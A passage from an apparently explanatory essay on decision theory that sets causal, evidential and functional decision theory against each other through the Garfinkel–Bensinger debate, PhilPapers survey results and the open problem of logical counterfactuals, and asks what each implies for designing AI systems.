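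He grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a whole population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, no matter how the agent came to face them, and by that test CDT generally wins. He says he can't prove that his test is the right one. Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove that theirs is either, so they need an argument for step 3 besides the wealth of FDT's followers.

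## Are philosophers and AI researchers asking the same question?

Causal decision theorists and MIRI's researchers may be unable to agree on a test because they want to test different things. A decision theory can be an account of what makes a choice rational or a method for making choices. Garfinkel thinks academic philosophers mostly want the account and AI researchers mostly want the method, and that they often misunderstand each other as a result. If he is right, causal decision theory could be the correct theory of rational choice even if nobody should build a machine that follows it.

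### Criterion and procedure

The distinction is familiar from ethics. Utilitarians believe the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. A utilitarian doctor might try to work out, for every patient, whether lying about the diagnosis would do more good than telling the truth. She would be slow and often wrong, and patients who found out how she thinks would stop trusting her. She would probably do more good by always telling the truth.

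A utilitarian can accept all of this. Utilitarianism is a criterion of rightness, a claim about what makes an act right, while always telling the truth is a decision procedure. Sometimes the procedure will lead the doctor to tell a patient a harmful truth. She then acts wrongly by the utilitarian criterion, even though she was right to adopt the procedure. These two judgments are consistent because adopting the procedure and telling a particular patient the truth are different acts.

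Garfinkel makes the same distinction in decision theory, between R_CDT and P_CDT. R_CDT is the claim, either true or false, that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is the procedure of taking only the actions that are rational according to R_CDT. Because P_CDT is an algorithm, we can ask whether it is useful, but not whether it is true.

Garfinkel also tries to state the success-first view as a criterion, which he calls R_UDT. Under R_UDT, an action is rational only if the best procedure would choose it. The best procedure is the one that would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it all its life. Garfinkel thinks that philosophers usually mean R_CDT when they talk about CDT, while people in AI safety usually mean P_CDT.

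### A true theory that nobody should follow

Someone who accepts R_CDT should judge every choice by what it would cause, including the choice of a decision procedure. If predictors are going to examine them, adopting P_CDT causes bad results, so R_CDT recommends adopting a different procedure. This makes R_CDT self-effacing, meaning that it sometimes recommends against using the procedure that always satisfies it.

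So a believer in R_CDT can say that it is rational to take both boxes, and also that, before the predictor makes her prediction, it is rational to turn yourself into a one-boxer or build a machine that takes one box. If you turn yourself into a one-boxer, you will later act irrationally and probably leave with a million dollars.

Garfinkel is tentatively sympathetic to R_CDT, but he doesn't think anyone should build AI systems that always do what CDT recommends. He knows a few other people who favour CDT, and as far as he knows none of them wants such systems either.

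This position weakens the argument that FDT must be correct because its followers get rich. Their wealth shows that FDT is a good procedure to have, which a believer in R_CDT can accept. MacAskill complained on these grounds that FDT "is not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He thought that if Yudkowsky and Soares were looking for the best procedure, it was odd to treat FDT as a rival to two criteria. But Yudkowsky and Soares presented their paper as a study of normative principles, so philosophers had good reason to read FDT as a criterion.

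### Would the rival theories build the same machine?

Garfinkel thinks people working on AI safety don't urgently need to know which of the rival criteria is true, because the criteria mostly have the same implications for what to build.

The example of the one-boxing machine supports his view. Suppose a predictor will examine a machine's code next week, and the developer can still change the code today. Whether she accepts CDT, EDT or FDT, she should expect a one-boxing machine to win far more money, because her choice of code both causes the prediction and is evidence about it. The same is true if the boxes are transparent, even though an agent following EDT would then take both.

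The case of two copies of an agent also supports his view, at least if the developer wants both copies to do well. She controls both, so she should make them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

But Garfinkel points out that if R_CDT is true, a copy that can rewrite itself should commit to defecting, because its twin is already running. The best procedure to give a pair of agents can therefore differ from the best procedure for one of them to adopt.

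He suspects that the criteria also differ on what to build in some cases where acausal cooperation matters, though he says his views on this aren't settled. For example, suppose two companies each build a negotiating system. The systems will meet once, can't inspect each other, and face the same payoffs as the copies. The two chief engineers had the same training and read the same papers, and each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same design choice. If an engineer follows EDT, she values a system that cooperates at 1.8 and one that defects at 1.2, so she builds the cooperator. If she follows CDT, she treats the other company's design as fixed. A defector is then worth 1 more whatever that design is, so she builds the defector. Under FDT, her choice depends on whether the engineers are working through the same reasoning or just happen to have similar tastes.

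Newcomb's problem can divide developers in the same way. If the predictor filled the boxes last year after studying the developer, the developer's choice of code no longer affects their contents, so CDT recommends building a machine that takes both boxes.

So Garfinkel's claim holds when the developer's choice comes before everything that matters, or when one developer controls all the systems involved. A company testing its own products often meets one of these conditions. They are less likely to be met when several companies with similar staff and methods build similar systems at the same time. A developer in that situation who wants to know what to build may need to know which criterion is correct.

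### Good decisions in machines and brains

Bensinger thinks philosophers and AI researchers are asking the same question, whether they ask what makes a decision good in a brain or in an AI. People and calculators add in different ways, but the rules of arithmetic are the same for both. If somebody invented a way to copy brains tomorrow, defenders of CDT could face a real prisoner's dilemma against a twin. If they followed their theory, they would defect and do worse than people who cooperated.

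Garfinkel agrees with Bensinger about brains and machines, but Garfinkel's distinction is between a criterion and a procedure, and both humans and machines can have both. Bensinger's point works better against critics of FDT who say that decision theory is about rationality and that programming an AI is a different subject.

Bensinger replies more directly that MIRI cares about the criterion too. He says its researchers are more interested in general truths about good reasoning than in any particular algorithm. This is partly why they called their theory "functional" and not "algorithmic". The theory is about which outputs an agent produces, so an agent following FDT can cooperate with a machine that produces the same outputs by a completely different method. MIRI wouldn't mind if good reasoning arose in an AI system by accident, as long as the system was safe and reliable and people could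 still see what mattered for its safety.

MIRI's researchers write out algorithms because, Bensinger says, this helps them find out what a rule really recommends. Academic philosophers do this too. CDT gives no stable advice in Death in Damascus, so the philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed step-by-step ways to deliberate.

According to Bensinger, MIRI worked on decision theory because its researchers thought the strange advice of CDT and EDT was a sign that people misunderstand something basic about decisions, including what makes them right. They hoped that clearing this up would help explain how optimisation works. Bensinger says that fear of somebody building CDT into an AI was never the reason for the work.

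Garfinkel doubts that finding the right criterion would help much with this. He argues that discovering that happiness is the only thing that matters wouldn't teach us much computer science, and he expects the same of discovering what makes a decision rational. Bensinger thinks this is the wrong comparison, because probability theory is also about how people ought to reason, and it is very useful for understanding minds and machines.

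The comparison with probability is good, but it assumes some of what is in dispute. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent is failing if its probabilities expose it to a Dutch book. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about which agent is failing, and a believer in R_CDT thinks the one-boxer needlessly gave up $1,000.

### Can a theory be true if it recommends against itself?

To find out where he and Bensinger disagree, Garfinkel writes out the argument against R_CDT in steps:

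1. Over their lifetimes, agents that implement P_CDT earn less expected utility than agents that implement certain other procedures.
2. Agents should implement whichever procedure will earn them the most.
3. So agents should not implement P_CDT.
4. If agents should not implement the procedure that always satisfies a criterion, the criterion is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

A believer in R_CDT can accept the first three steps. Garfinkel calls step 4 "No Self-Effacement". It has little support in ethics, where most philosophers think a theory can recommend against itself and still be true.

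Parfit defended the same view about rationality in 1984, using an example of Schelling's. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him wildly irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. Parfit held that taking the drug was rational even though it made the man act irrationally.

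This example helps a defender of CDT more than the utilitarian doctor does. The doctor's problem is partly that she is slow and makes mistakes, but CDT recommends against itself even to a flawless reasoner if somebody can predict what they will do. The robber is like the predictor, since he responds to what the man would do if threatened. The cases still differ because the drugged man can't think, while a one-boxer may be thinking perfectly clearly. Bensinger asks whether it makes sense to call two-boxing correct if a better prepared and more disciplined version of you would have taken one box.

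R_UDT has its own problem, because in cases such as Bomb it violates a principle that Garfinkel calls "Don't Make Things Worse", under which a decision can't be rational if it would definitely make things worse. The principle is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs.

Garfinkel says that no criterion can satisfy both Don't Make Things Worse and No Self-Effacement. Suppose you will face two transparent boxes tomorrow, and today you can take a pill that will make you leave the $1,000 behind whatever you see. The predictor hasn't examined you yet, so the pill is worth nearly a million dollars, and a sensible criterion should recommend it. But when you leave the $1,000 behind tomorrow, you will definitely be worse off than if you had taken the money, so Don't Make Things Worse implies that your decision will be irrational. No Self-Effacement requires that a procedure that is rational to adopt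 never produce irrational decisions. A criterion could therefore satisfy both principles only by recommending against the pill, which would be very hard to defend.

Garfinkel gives up No Self-Effacement. In his version of the case, the pill will make you open a transparent box even if you can see a bomb inside. He thinks taking the pill could be rational but opening the box would be deeply irrational. He calls this an intuition and doesn't know how to argue for it.

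Bensinger answers that people who believe R_CDT can't really keep the principle Don't Make Things Worse. Under their theory, they should adopt son-of-CDT, a procedure that will also sometimes leave the $1,000 behind and that still loses money to some blackmailers who can't exploit an agent following FDT. He asks why someone who is going to leave the $1,000 behind anyway shouldn't accept a theory on which that is rational.

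Garfinkel replies that the principle is about decisions, not policies. He feels strongly that you shouldn't do something that will definitely make things worse, but he has almost no objection to adopting a policy that will sometimes lead you to do so. Another participant doubts that most people's intuitions are this precise. "A rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounds as obvious as Garfinkel's version, but a rational person who took the pill would take such a decision. This objection is good and should make us give less weight to the intuition behind R_CDT, though Garfinkel can reply that the person stopped being fully rational when the pill took effect.

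Bensinger also thinks he doesn't need step 4, because it is enough that son-of-CDT gets less utility than FDT. Garfinkel asks how we are measuring this. By definition, adopting son-of-CDT causes the largest expected gain of any procedure the agent could adopt, so nothing beats it if we count only what the choice causes. FDT does better only if we also count correlations that the choice doesn't cause, and believers in R_CDT don't think those matter. Bensinger suggests comparing what agents actually win on average, but the two sides already disagree about which agents to include in the average.

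Someone who believes R_CDT has to assume that a rational procedure can produce irrational acts, and accept that rational people will sometimes plan to act irrationally. Someone who uses self-effacement to refute R_CDT has to assume that a rational procedure cannot produce irrational acts, and accept that rational people will sometimes knowingly make things worse for themselves. Self-effacement alone seems a fairly weak objection, since the story about the robber is so easy to accept. It is more worrying that CDT recommends becoming a different kind of agent in so many of the cases philosophers use to test decision theories, if the agent gets the chance early enough.

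### What if no criterion is correct?

So far, everyone has assumed that there is a fact about what makes a decision rational. The participant who questioned Garfinkel's intuition also questioned this, with a comparison to voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a single ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. So there is no perfect voting system, and perhaps there is no perfect criterion of rationality either. If everyone agrees that CDT never makes things worse in the moment and that UDT is the better general policy, it is unclear whether there is anything left to argue about.

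Garfinkel replies that when two of our beliefs about something conflict, we can often give up one and still believe in the thing. For example, someone might believe that it is always right to maximise happiness and always wrong to torture, and then think of a case where torture would maximise happiness. They would have to drop one of these beliefs, but they could still think that some acts are right.

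He does grant that there may be no correct criterion, and that the very idea of one may turn out to be "some spooky bit of nonsense". He uses "rational" for a basic concept that nobody can define in simpler terms, much as some people think of "truth". If no criterion is correct, he sees even less reason for AI researchers to read academic decision theory, because most of it would be about a question with no answer.

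Bensinger asks what could make Don't Make Things Worse correct. People might value following it for its own sake, but he doubts they value it enough to outweigh everything else they could gain. Following it might help people get other things they want, but he thinks UDT does this better. He would accept "nobody knows yet" as a temporary answer. He is also more charitable than Garfinkel toward academic work that rests on a mistake, since some ancient Greeks who thought the planets were intelligent beings still made many useful astronomical observations.

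If no criterion is correct, people could still calculate how different agents would do in a given situation, argue about which situations AI systems will face, and decide what they want to build. They could also disagree about what they value. One participant explained Bomb as a change in values. Before you look in the box, you care about all the ways things might turn out, but once you see the bomb, you care only about the world you are in. On this account, it isn't obvious whether you should act on your old values or your new ones, and the participant thought this made UDT less clearly better than CDT and EDT.

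In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that much of the dispute is about which question to ask. He describes the relevant choices as bad for you in your present situation but good for you in other situations, and as ones you would have committed to in advance. In his view, most defenders of CDT would accept that they ought to become a different kind of agent if they could, even though they would then no longer do what they consider right. He therefore thinks people disagree about how to reason and how to think about what they are doing when they decide, rather than about what is true. According to a MIRI researcher, Christiano also thinks that updateless theories are obviously more suitable for building AI than CDT or EDT.

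Bensinger disagrees about the first part, because he thinks causal decision theorists mistakenly imagine that they stand outside the physical world when they choose. Suppose you resolve to take one box, find that the transparent box is empty, and take the $1,000 after all. Your change of mind was part of what the predictor was predicting, though you may feel that you have got away with something.

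Garfinkel took this to be an argument from determinism and replied that such an argument would count against every criterion. If you couldn't have done otherwise, it makes no more sense to say you should have taken one box than to say you should have taken both. Bensinger answered that a choice is still a choice even if something determines it. His objection is that CDT compares outcomes that the problem rules out, such as winning $1,001,000 against a predictor who is never wrong.

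But Garfinkel pointed out that this objection also counts against R_UDT. If the predictor is never wrong and the boxes are transparent, nobody can see an empty box and then take only that box. So if agents should never aim at impossible outcomes, someone who sees an empty box can't be wrong to take both, although R_UDT implies that they are. Another participant, who largely agrees with FDT, thought agents should sometimes aim at outcomes their observations rule out, which means rejecting the principle that they should never aim at impossible ones.

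Christiano's view fits people like Garfinkel, who calls two-boxing rational but wants machines to take one box. They differ from MIRI mainly in what they call rational. Christiano's view fits the case of the two companies less well. There, an engineer who accepts CDT would build a different system from one who accepts EDT, even if they agreed about every other fact.

### Where philosophers stand

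Philosophers are divided about Newcomb's problem, and many have no view. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers around the world in 2020, and 1,785 completed the survey. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 714 of these skipped the Newcomb question or didn't know enough about it. Of the other 1,071, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% favoured one box, and most of the rest gave another answer, such as that they were undecided.

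Specialists are much less divided. In the breakdown by field in the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists (about 35 people) favoured two boxes and 21% (about 10) favoured one. The post's author favours one-boxing and calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". Among philosophers at leading departments, the only fields with more one-boxers than two-boxers were aesthetics and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, each with fewer than 20 respondents.

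Opinion has hardly changed since Bourget and Chalmers ran their first survey in 2009. In comparable departments, support for two boxes went from 31.4% to 31.2%, and support for one box from 21.3% to 20.1%. These figures are lower than the others because they include people who skipped the question.

The specialists' answers are some evidence for CDT, since specialists have thought about the problem more than most people. But Bourget and Chalmers warn that the survey can't show whether studying a field changes people's views or people with certain views choose to study it. The question also doesn't separate the criterion from the procedure. A philosopher who answers "two boxes" may still want AI systems to take one, as Garfinkel does. One-boxers may accept EDT and reject FDT.

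*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* provides some evidence against one explanation of why academic decision theorists disagree with the researchers around MIRI. Some people think the disagreement depends on whether you identify with your algorithm or with your body. If you are your algorithm, it may seem natural to treat a copy's choice as your own. If this explanation were right, we would expect academic decision theorists to identify with their bodies. But 67% of decision theorists at leading departments think personal identity is a matter of psychology, compared with 44% of all philosophers there. Only 8% of them think that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill the person, compared with 54% of all philosophers. These samples are small, since only 18 decision theorists answered the first question and 12 the second.

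## Is functional decision theory defined well enough to use as a model?

Whether FDT is a criterion or a procedure, nobody can use it to predict or design an AI system without working out what it recommends. That requires knowing what else would be different if the agent's decision function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding this out, which they call the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. MacAskill is more critical in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he says this gap makes FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

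### Supposing what the agent won't do

A deterministic program can give only one output for a given input. Suppose an AI system can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, and its code leads it to take the $100. To make that choice, it had to consider what would happen if it took the $1. But the claim that this program returns "$1" on this input is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and it isn't obvious what else would be true if the program did return "$1".

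EDT's formula divides by the probability of the act, so an agent that is certain it won't take the $1 would have to divide by zero. The natural fix is to leave the agent slightly unsure, since a cosmic ray could always strike its circuits and make it do the opposite of what it decided.

Soares and Fallenstein use the cosmic ray to show why this repair fails. In a version with figures from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent struck by a ray has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. An EDT agent that is almost certain it will take $1 rather than $100 reasons that, if it took the $100, a ray would almost certainly be the reason, and it would lose $900 overall. It therefore takes the $1, as it expected, and never finds out that its worry was unfounded. Its mistake is to treat the check-up as a result of taking the $100, when a ray would have caused both.

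Few agents would fall into this trap by accident. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the agent must think the chance that its own program picks the $100 is less than about nine in a million. People are rarely that sure of themselves, but a program that can read its own code might be. It could even reason its way into the trap. Suppose it can prove that it would take the $1 if it found a proof that it does, because taking the $100 would then mean that its hardware had failed. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. The agent can therefore prove that it takes the $1, and finding that proof leads it to do so.

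CDT and FDT avoid the trap because they set the choice to "$100" without changing the probability of a ray, but it is hard to define what else FDT should hold fixed.

### Drawing a graph

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to define this for UDT. One gives the agent a graph like CDT's causal diagrams, with extra arrows for logical connections. A node, A, stands for the agent's algorithm. The agent goes through every policy f, sets A to f, updates everything the arrows lead to, and works out the expected utility:

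EU(f) = Σ P(o | do(A = f)) × U(o)

It then follows the policy with the highest total.

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the copy case, but against an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time. In the correct graph, arrows run from A to both players' moves, and the opponent's move also depends on a random source. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. If the graph leaves out the arrow from A to the opponent's move, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, so the agent defects.

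So drawing the arrow already decides the answer, and nobody knows how to draw it in general. A detailed description of the world lists molecules or lines of code, and the agent has to recognise its own algorithm in that list, even if somebody has disguised it or written it in another programming language. Finding exact copies isn't enough, because the 80% opponent isn't one. Another opponent might rely on a rough mental model of the agent and never refer to its algorithm at all.

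Yudkowsky and Soares leave the same gap, since their formula takes the map of dependencies as an input. They call working out these dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. They also consider avoiding the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the agent's real function. To change her prediction, the agent must suppose that she predicts as if the real function behaved like the new one, which brings back the original difficulty.

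### Searching for proofs

The other attempt uses no graph. It treats the agent's whole environment as a program, E, which contains every connection between the agent and everything else. The agent can look for proofs about what E returns if its own algorithm, A, returns a given policy. Any such proof must account for the copies and predictors inside E, so nobody needs to mark them in advance.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. The procedure is this:

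1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best.
2. Go through the policies one at a time. If there is a proof of "if A returns this policy, then E returns this outcome", adopt the policy and stop.
3. If no policy has such a proof, go on to the next outcome.
4. If the whole search fails, adopt the policy that comes first in the alphabet.

Soares and Fallenstein apply this to retro blackmail, where the blackmailer uses the agent's original code to predict whether it would pay. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The search begins with the best outcome, 0, and tries "pay". An agent that pays gets blackmailed, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0. It then tries "refuse". The blackmailer's copy of the agent would refuse too, so he would leave the agent alone. There is therefore a proof that refusing leads to 0, and the agent refuses.

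No computer could carry out this search, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want to define the best policy, not compute it. But the definition can also fail in a world with random events, where there may be no proof that a policy leads to any particular outcome.

An agent that follows the procedure can also lose because it predicts too well. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human who has heard that UDT agents are powerful predictors writes 9. The UDT agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

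The most serious fault comes from reasoning from false assumptions, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything. Suppose a program always returns Low, and the payoffs for High, Medium and Low are 3, 2 and 1. We can prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't return Medium, so we can also prove "if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3". If the search tries Medium first, it selects Medium as the best policy for this program, although High has a higher payoff.

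This can't happen when the procedure evaluates itself. If there were a proof in arithmetic that the procedure rejects some policy, the procedure would calculate that this policy leads to the best outcome and adopt it, which is a contradiction. But a researcher who uses UDT as a model will often want to evaluate some other program, and then the definition can produce absurd results. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether even a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

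Using probabilities instead of proofs would handle random events. But the agent would then have to condition on an output that it may know it won't produce, which is what caused EDT's problem in the cosmic ray case. Demski, in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points to a related theory called modal UDT, which defines what is possible in terms of what the agent can prove. This gives even a deterministic agent a well-defined set of possibilities to compare, though Demski presents it only as a toy model.

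### Does the agent have to suppose something impossible?

Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, and stop once they derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. An agent could avoid this by not drawing every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. But then it would be certain of the basic facts of arithmetic and uncertain of things they imply, so its beliefs wouldn't be ordinary probabilities.

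Schwarz wonders why the agent can't suppose something possible, such as that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "The agent's algorithm returns 'one box'" is an impossible supposition only if "the agent's algorithm" refers to one particular function. If it means whatever algorithm the agent has, the sentence could have been true, because the agent could have had a different algorithm. This reading suits humans well, since few people know their own algorithm, but it may not suit an AI system that can read its source code and is certain which function it runs.

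Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks that even such a system could coherently suppose something impossible by giving the symbols an unusual meaning, while a theorist who describes its beliefs keeps ordinary logic and probability. This answers the worry about probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which unusual meanings are reasonable, and Kocurek accepts that this depends on context.

Under the possible supposition, FDT may also no longer recommend cooperating in the twin's dilemma, one of its best-known recommendations. Kocurek argues that the supposition gives FDT's usual answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus, but doesn't list the twin's dilemma. The predictor and Death base their predictions on the agent, so they would have predicted something different if the agent had had a different algorithm. The agent's twin in the next room, however, would normally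 still have the old algorithm, so the agent seems to have no reason to cooperate unless it also supposes that whatever changed its own algorithm changed the twin's.

### Which other computations would change?

An FDT agent also has to know which other things compute its function, and MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, it runs the same algorithm. The physical object is the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs an agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols.

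This example is weaker than it looks, because under either reading the foreign calculator works out the sum, and its display would change if the sum were different. FDT needs only this dependence, and a known rule for translating one output into the other is enough to establish it. Similarly, if an agent's twin were written in a programming language that swapped capital and small letters, the agent could prove that the translation doesn't change what the program does.

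MacAskill also gives a stronger version of the objection. If we can choose any translation we like, we can read many physical processes as running many different algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under some translation, then imagining a different output from the algorithm would mean imagining a different economy. Demski agrees that a good account must rule this out and that this is one of the main obstacles. He adds that FDT isn't the only theory that needs such an account. For example, if suffering depends on which computations a brain performs, there has to be a fact about which ones it performs.

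FDT's recommendation is even harder to determine when a predictor runs a similar program. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs last year's version of an AI system, which has made the same choice as the present version in 95% of past cases. If the old version's output depends on the new one's to that degree, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. If the two outputs are merely correlated, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. We can't determine which calculation to use from the 95% figure, because the two versions might share the code that handles this problem, or the engineers might have replaced that code with something that usually gives the same answer.

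Yudkowsky and Soares treat an imperfect predictor as an accurate copy that sometimes makes a mistake, like a calculator hit by a cosmic ray. But last year's version of an agent correctly computes a different function from this year's, so it isn't a faulty copy. Asking what it would return if this year's function returned something else means asking how one mathematical fact would change if another did.

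MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice would change abruptly for no good reason. In a series of Newcomb's problems, something like a lesion could affect both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, with the process slightly more like a predictor in each case than in the last. At some point FDT's advice would switch from two boxes to one, though almost nothing has changed. Demski answers that any expected-utility theory's advice changes suddenly when one option's expected utility overtakes another's. This is a fair answer if dependence comes in degrees, and he gives an example of how it might. In it, a predictor goes by nationality, and a Scottish agent takes two boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the agent supposes that it takes one box, it might suppose that those 10% do so too. But nobody has explained how to measure such dependence.

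### Does CDT have the same problem?

Defenders of FDT reply that CDT relies on unexplained suppositions too. A deterministic agent following CDT also has to suppose that it does something it won't do, and it takes its causal diagram as given. Soares and Fallenstein add that it isn't always clear what the agent's act is. A computer might overheat if one option takes more computation than another, and a diagram that shows the act as a single node omits this. They also cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would be hard to say where that system ended and its environment began.

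Demski thinks FDT's dependencies may sometimes be easier to learn. A robot that plays many rounds against an exact simulation of itself might learn more easily that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. Ordinary methods for discovering causes might then produce these dependencies by accident, though he admits that this would be a poor foundation for a theory.

He once argued that CDT also needs logical counterfactuals, because physics is mathematics. He dropped this argument after a reader pointed out that we can calculate what a physical system would do if its state suddenly changed. Such a change doesn't contradict arithmetic, even if it breaks a law of nature.

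CDT fares better in this comparison because we can discover causes by experiment. Researchers can assign people to different acts at random and see what happens, but they can't make a function return a different answer for half the participants. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, FDT therefore has "an epistemic problem". We can't yet say how, even in principle, an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know.

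### Adding mechanisms to the graph

The same paper, by Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, does make other parts of FDT more precise. They give each variable in a causal diagram a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of an agent's act, D, is its decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from R to D, and another path runs from R through the predictor's method to her prediction. CDT and FDT then have these formulas for expected utility:

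CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

Causal decision theory (CDT) sets the act and cuts its link to the agent's decision rule, so the prediction stays the same. Functional decision theory (FDT) sets the rule instead, which changes both the act and the prediction. FDT also doesn't condition on what the agent has seen.

These formulas clear up some confusions. For example, they show that FDT takes one box when both boxes are transparent because it is updateless, not because it uses logical dependence. Updateless CDT would do the same.

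The graphs also show why some puzzles are badly defined. Suppose a predictor fills a transparent box if and only if she expects the agent to take that box alone. An agent could adopt the rule of taking only that box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full, and then her prediction would always be wrong. The puzzle makes sense if she predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because the agent's rule determines that.

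But the graphs don't show what else changes when the rule does. In the twin's dilemma, changing an agent's rule could mean changing how its source code compiles only on its own computer, which doesn't affect the twin, or everywhere, which changes the twin too. These two readings need different graphs. FDT uses the graph in which the twin changes, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* takes the arrows as given.

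The paper suggests that an updateless form of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only correlations, which researchers can observe. Updateless EDT seems to differ from FDT only in doubtful cases such as the smoking lesion. This is sensible practical advice, but a researcher who follows it loses the distinction between copies and mere correlations, which was one of the main reasons for inventing FDT. In the case of last year's version, an agent using updateless EDT takes one box whatever explains the 95% agreement.

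### Logical uncertainty

An agent might instead get the dependencies from its own uncertainty. Until it finishes deciding, it doesn't know what its program will return, although the answer is fixed. Mathematicians are in a similar position with unproved conjectures, and they can still reason about them. If an agent could assign probabilities to mathematical claims, it could estimate how likely last year's version of the program is to return "one box" given that this year's version does.

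Logical induction, a method that MIRI researchers published in 2016, assigns such probabilities. It starts with poor estimates and improves them over time, and it doesn't require working out everything that follows from existing beliefs. Demski thinks this largely answers the worry about incoherent probabilities. But so far it has produced only an evidential kind of supposition, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not others. And if the agent becomes almost certain of its own output, it may face the cosmic-ray problem again.

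Logical induction also fits badly with UDT. A UDT agent judges policies by its starting beliefs, which must already cover everything it could learn, so that an observation only narrows down the possibilities. Logical induction starts with very uninformed beliefs, and their structure changes as it runs.

For example, suppose the predictor in Dai's coin-toss case, who asks for $100 on heads and may pay $10,000 on tails, replaces the coin toss with whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. UDT should judge the offer by the beliefs the agent had before it calculated the digit, when odd and even seemed equally likely. But if UDT uses beliefs from too early, the agent won't yet have worked out that the predictor's program simulates it, and will see no reason to pay. There is no agreed rule for how far back to go.

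Recent formal work has mostly avoided these difficulties. The 2025 stability proofs by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport assume that an agent can already calculate the expected utility of each policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from the same year, builds on EDT, so it does not need logical counterfactuals.

### Where FDT gives a firm answer

Some problems don't need a general theory of logical counterfactuals. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that this is true of the classic cases, though a full statement of FDT would also need an account of how similar two algorithms are. If a predictor runs an agent's exact code on exactly the input the agent receives, her result would clearly change with the agent's output. The same is true of two copies with identical inputs, and of a program that is provably a translation of the agent's code into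 another language. In these cases, a researcher who knows the payoffs can say what an FDT agent would do.

FDT is less clear about copies with different inputs. If one copy is in a red room and the other in a blue room, they apply the same function to different inputs. Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for one input should hold its outputs for other inputs fixed, which FDT doesn't specify. If the colour of the room plainly makes no difference to the code, the agent may be able to prove that the two outputs match. But copies of an AI system that work for different customers get different instructions and data, and will often be unable to prove this.

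Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT well beyond the clear cases. In one example, ten agents each decide whether to pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents will vote because each knows that the others reason in the same way. This follows if all ten run the same function on the same input, but if they come from ten different developers, it is only a judgment that they are similar enough. In another example, somebody who would love to be fit but hates exercise decides whether to go to the gym today. She should assume that she will make the same choice today and next week if there are no relevant differences between them, but FDT doesn't define "relevant".

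Two researchers who both accept FDT could apply it correctly to a pair of AI systems trained on much the same data and still make opposite predictions about whether the systems will cooperate. Measurement can't easily settle this disagreement. The researchers can measure how often the two systems make the same choice, but this gives them only a correlation, which EDT could already use. To apply FDT, they would have to look inside the systems, find out whether the same mechanism produced both choices, and decide how alike two mechanisms have to be to count as the same.

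## What decision theories do trained language models show, and what shapes them?

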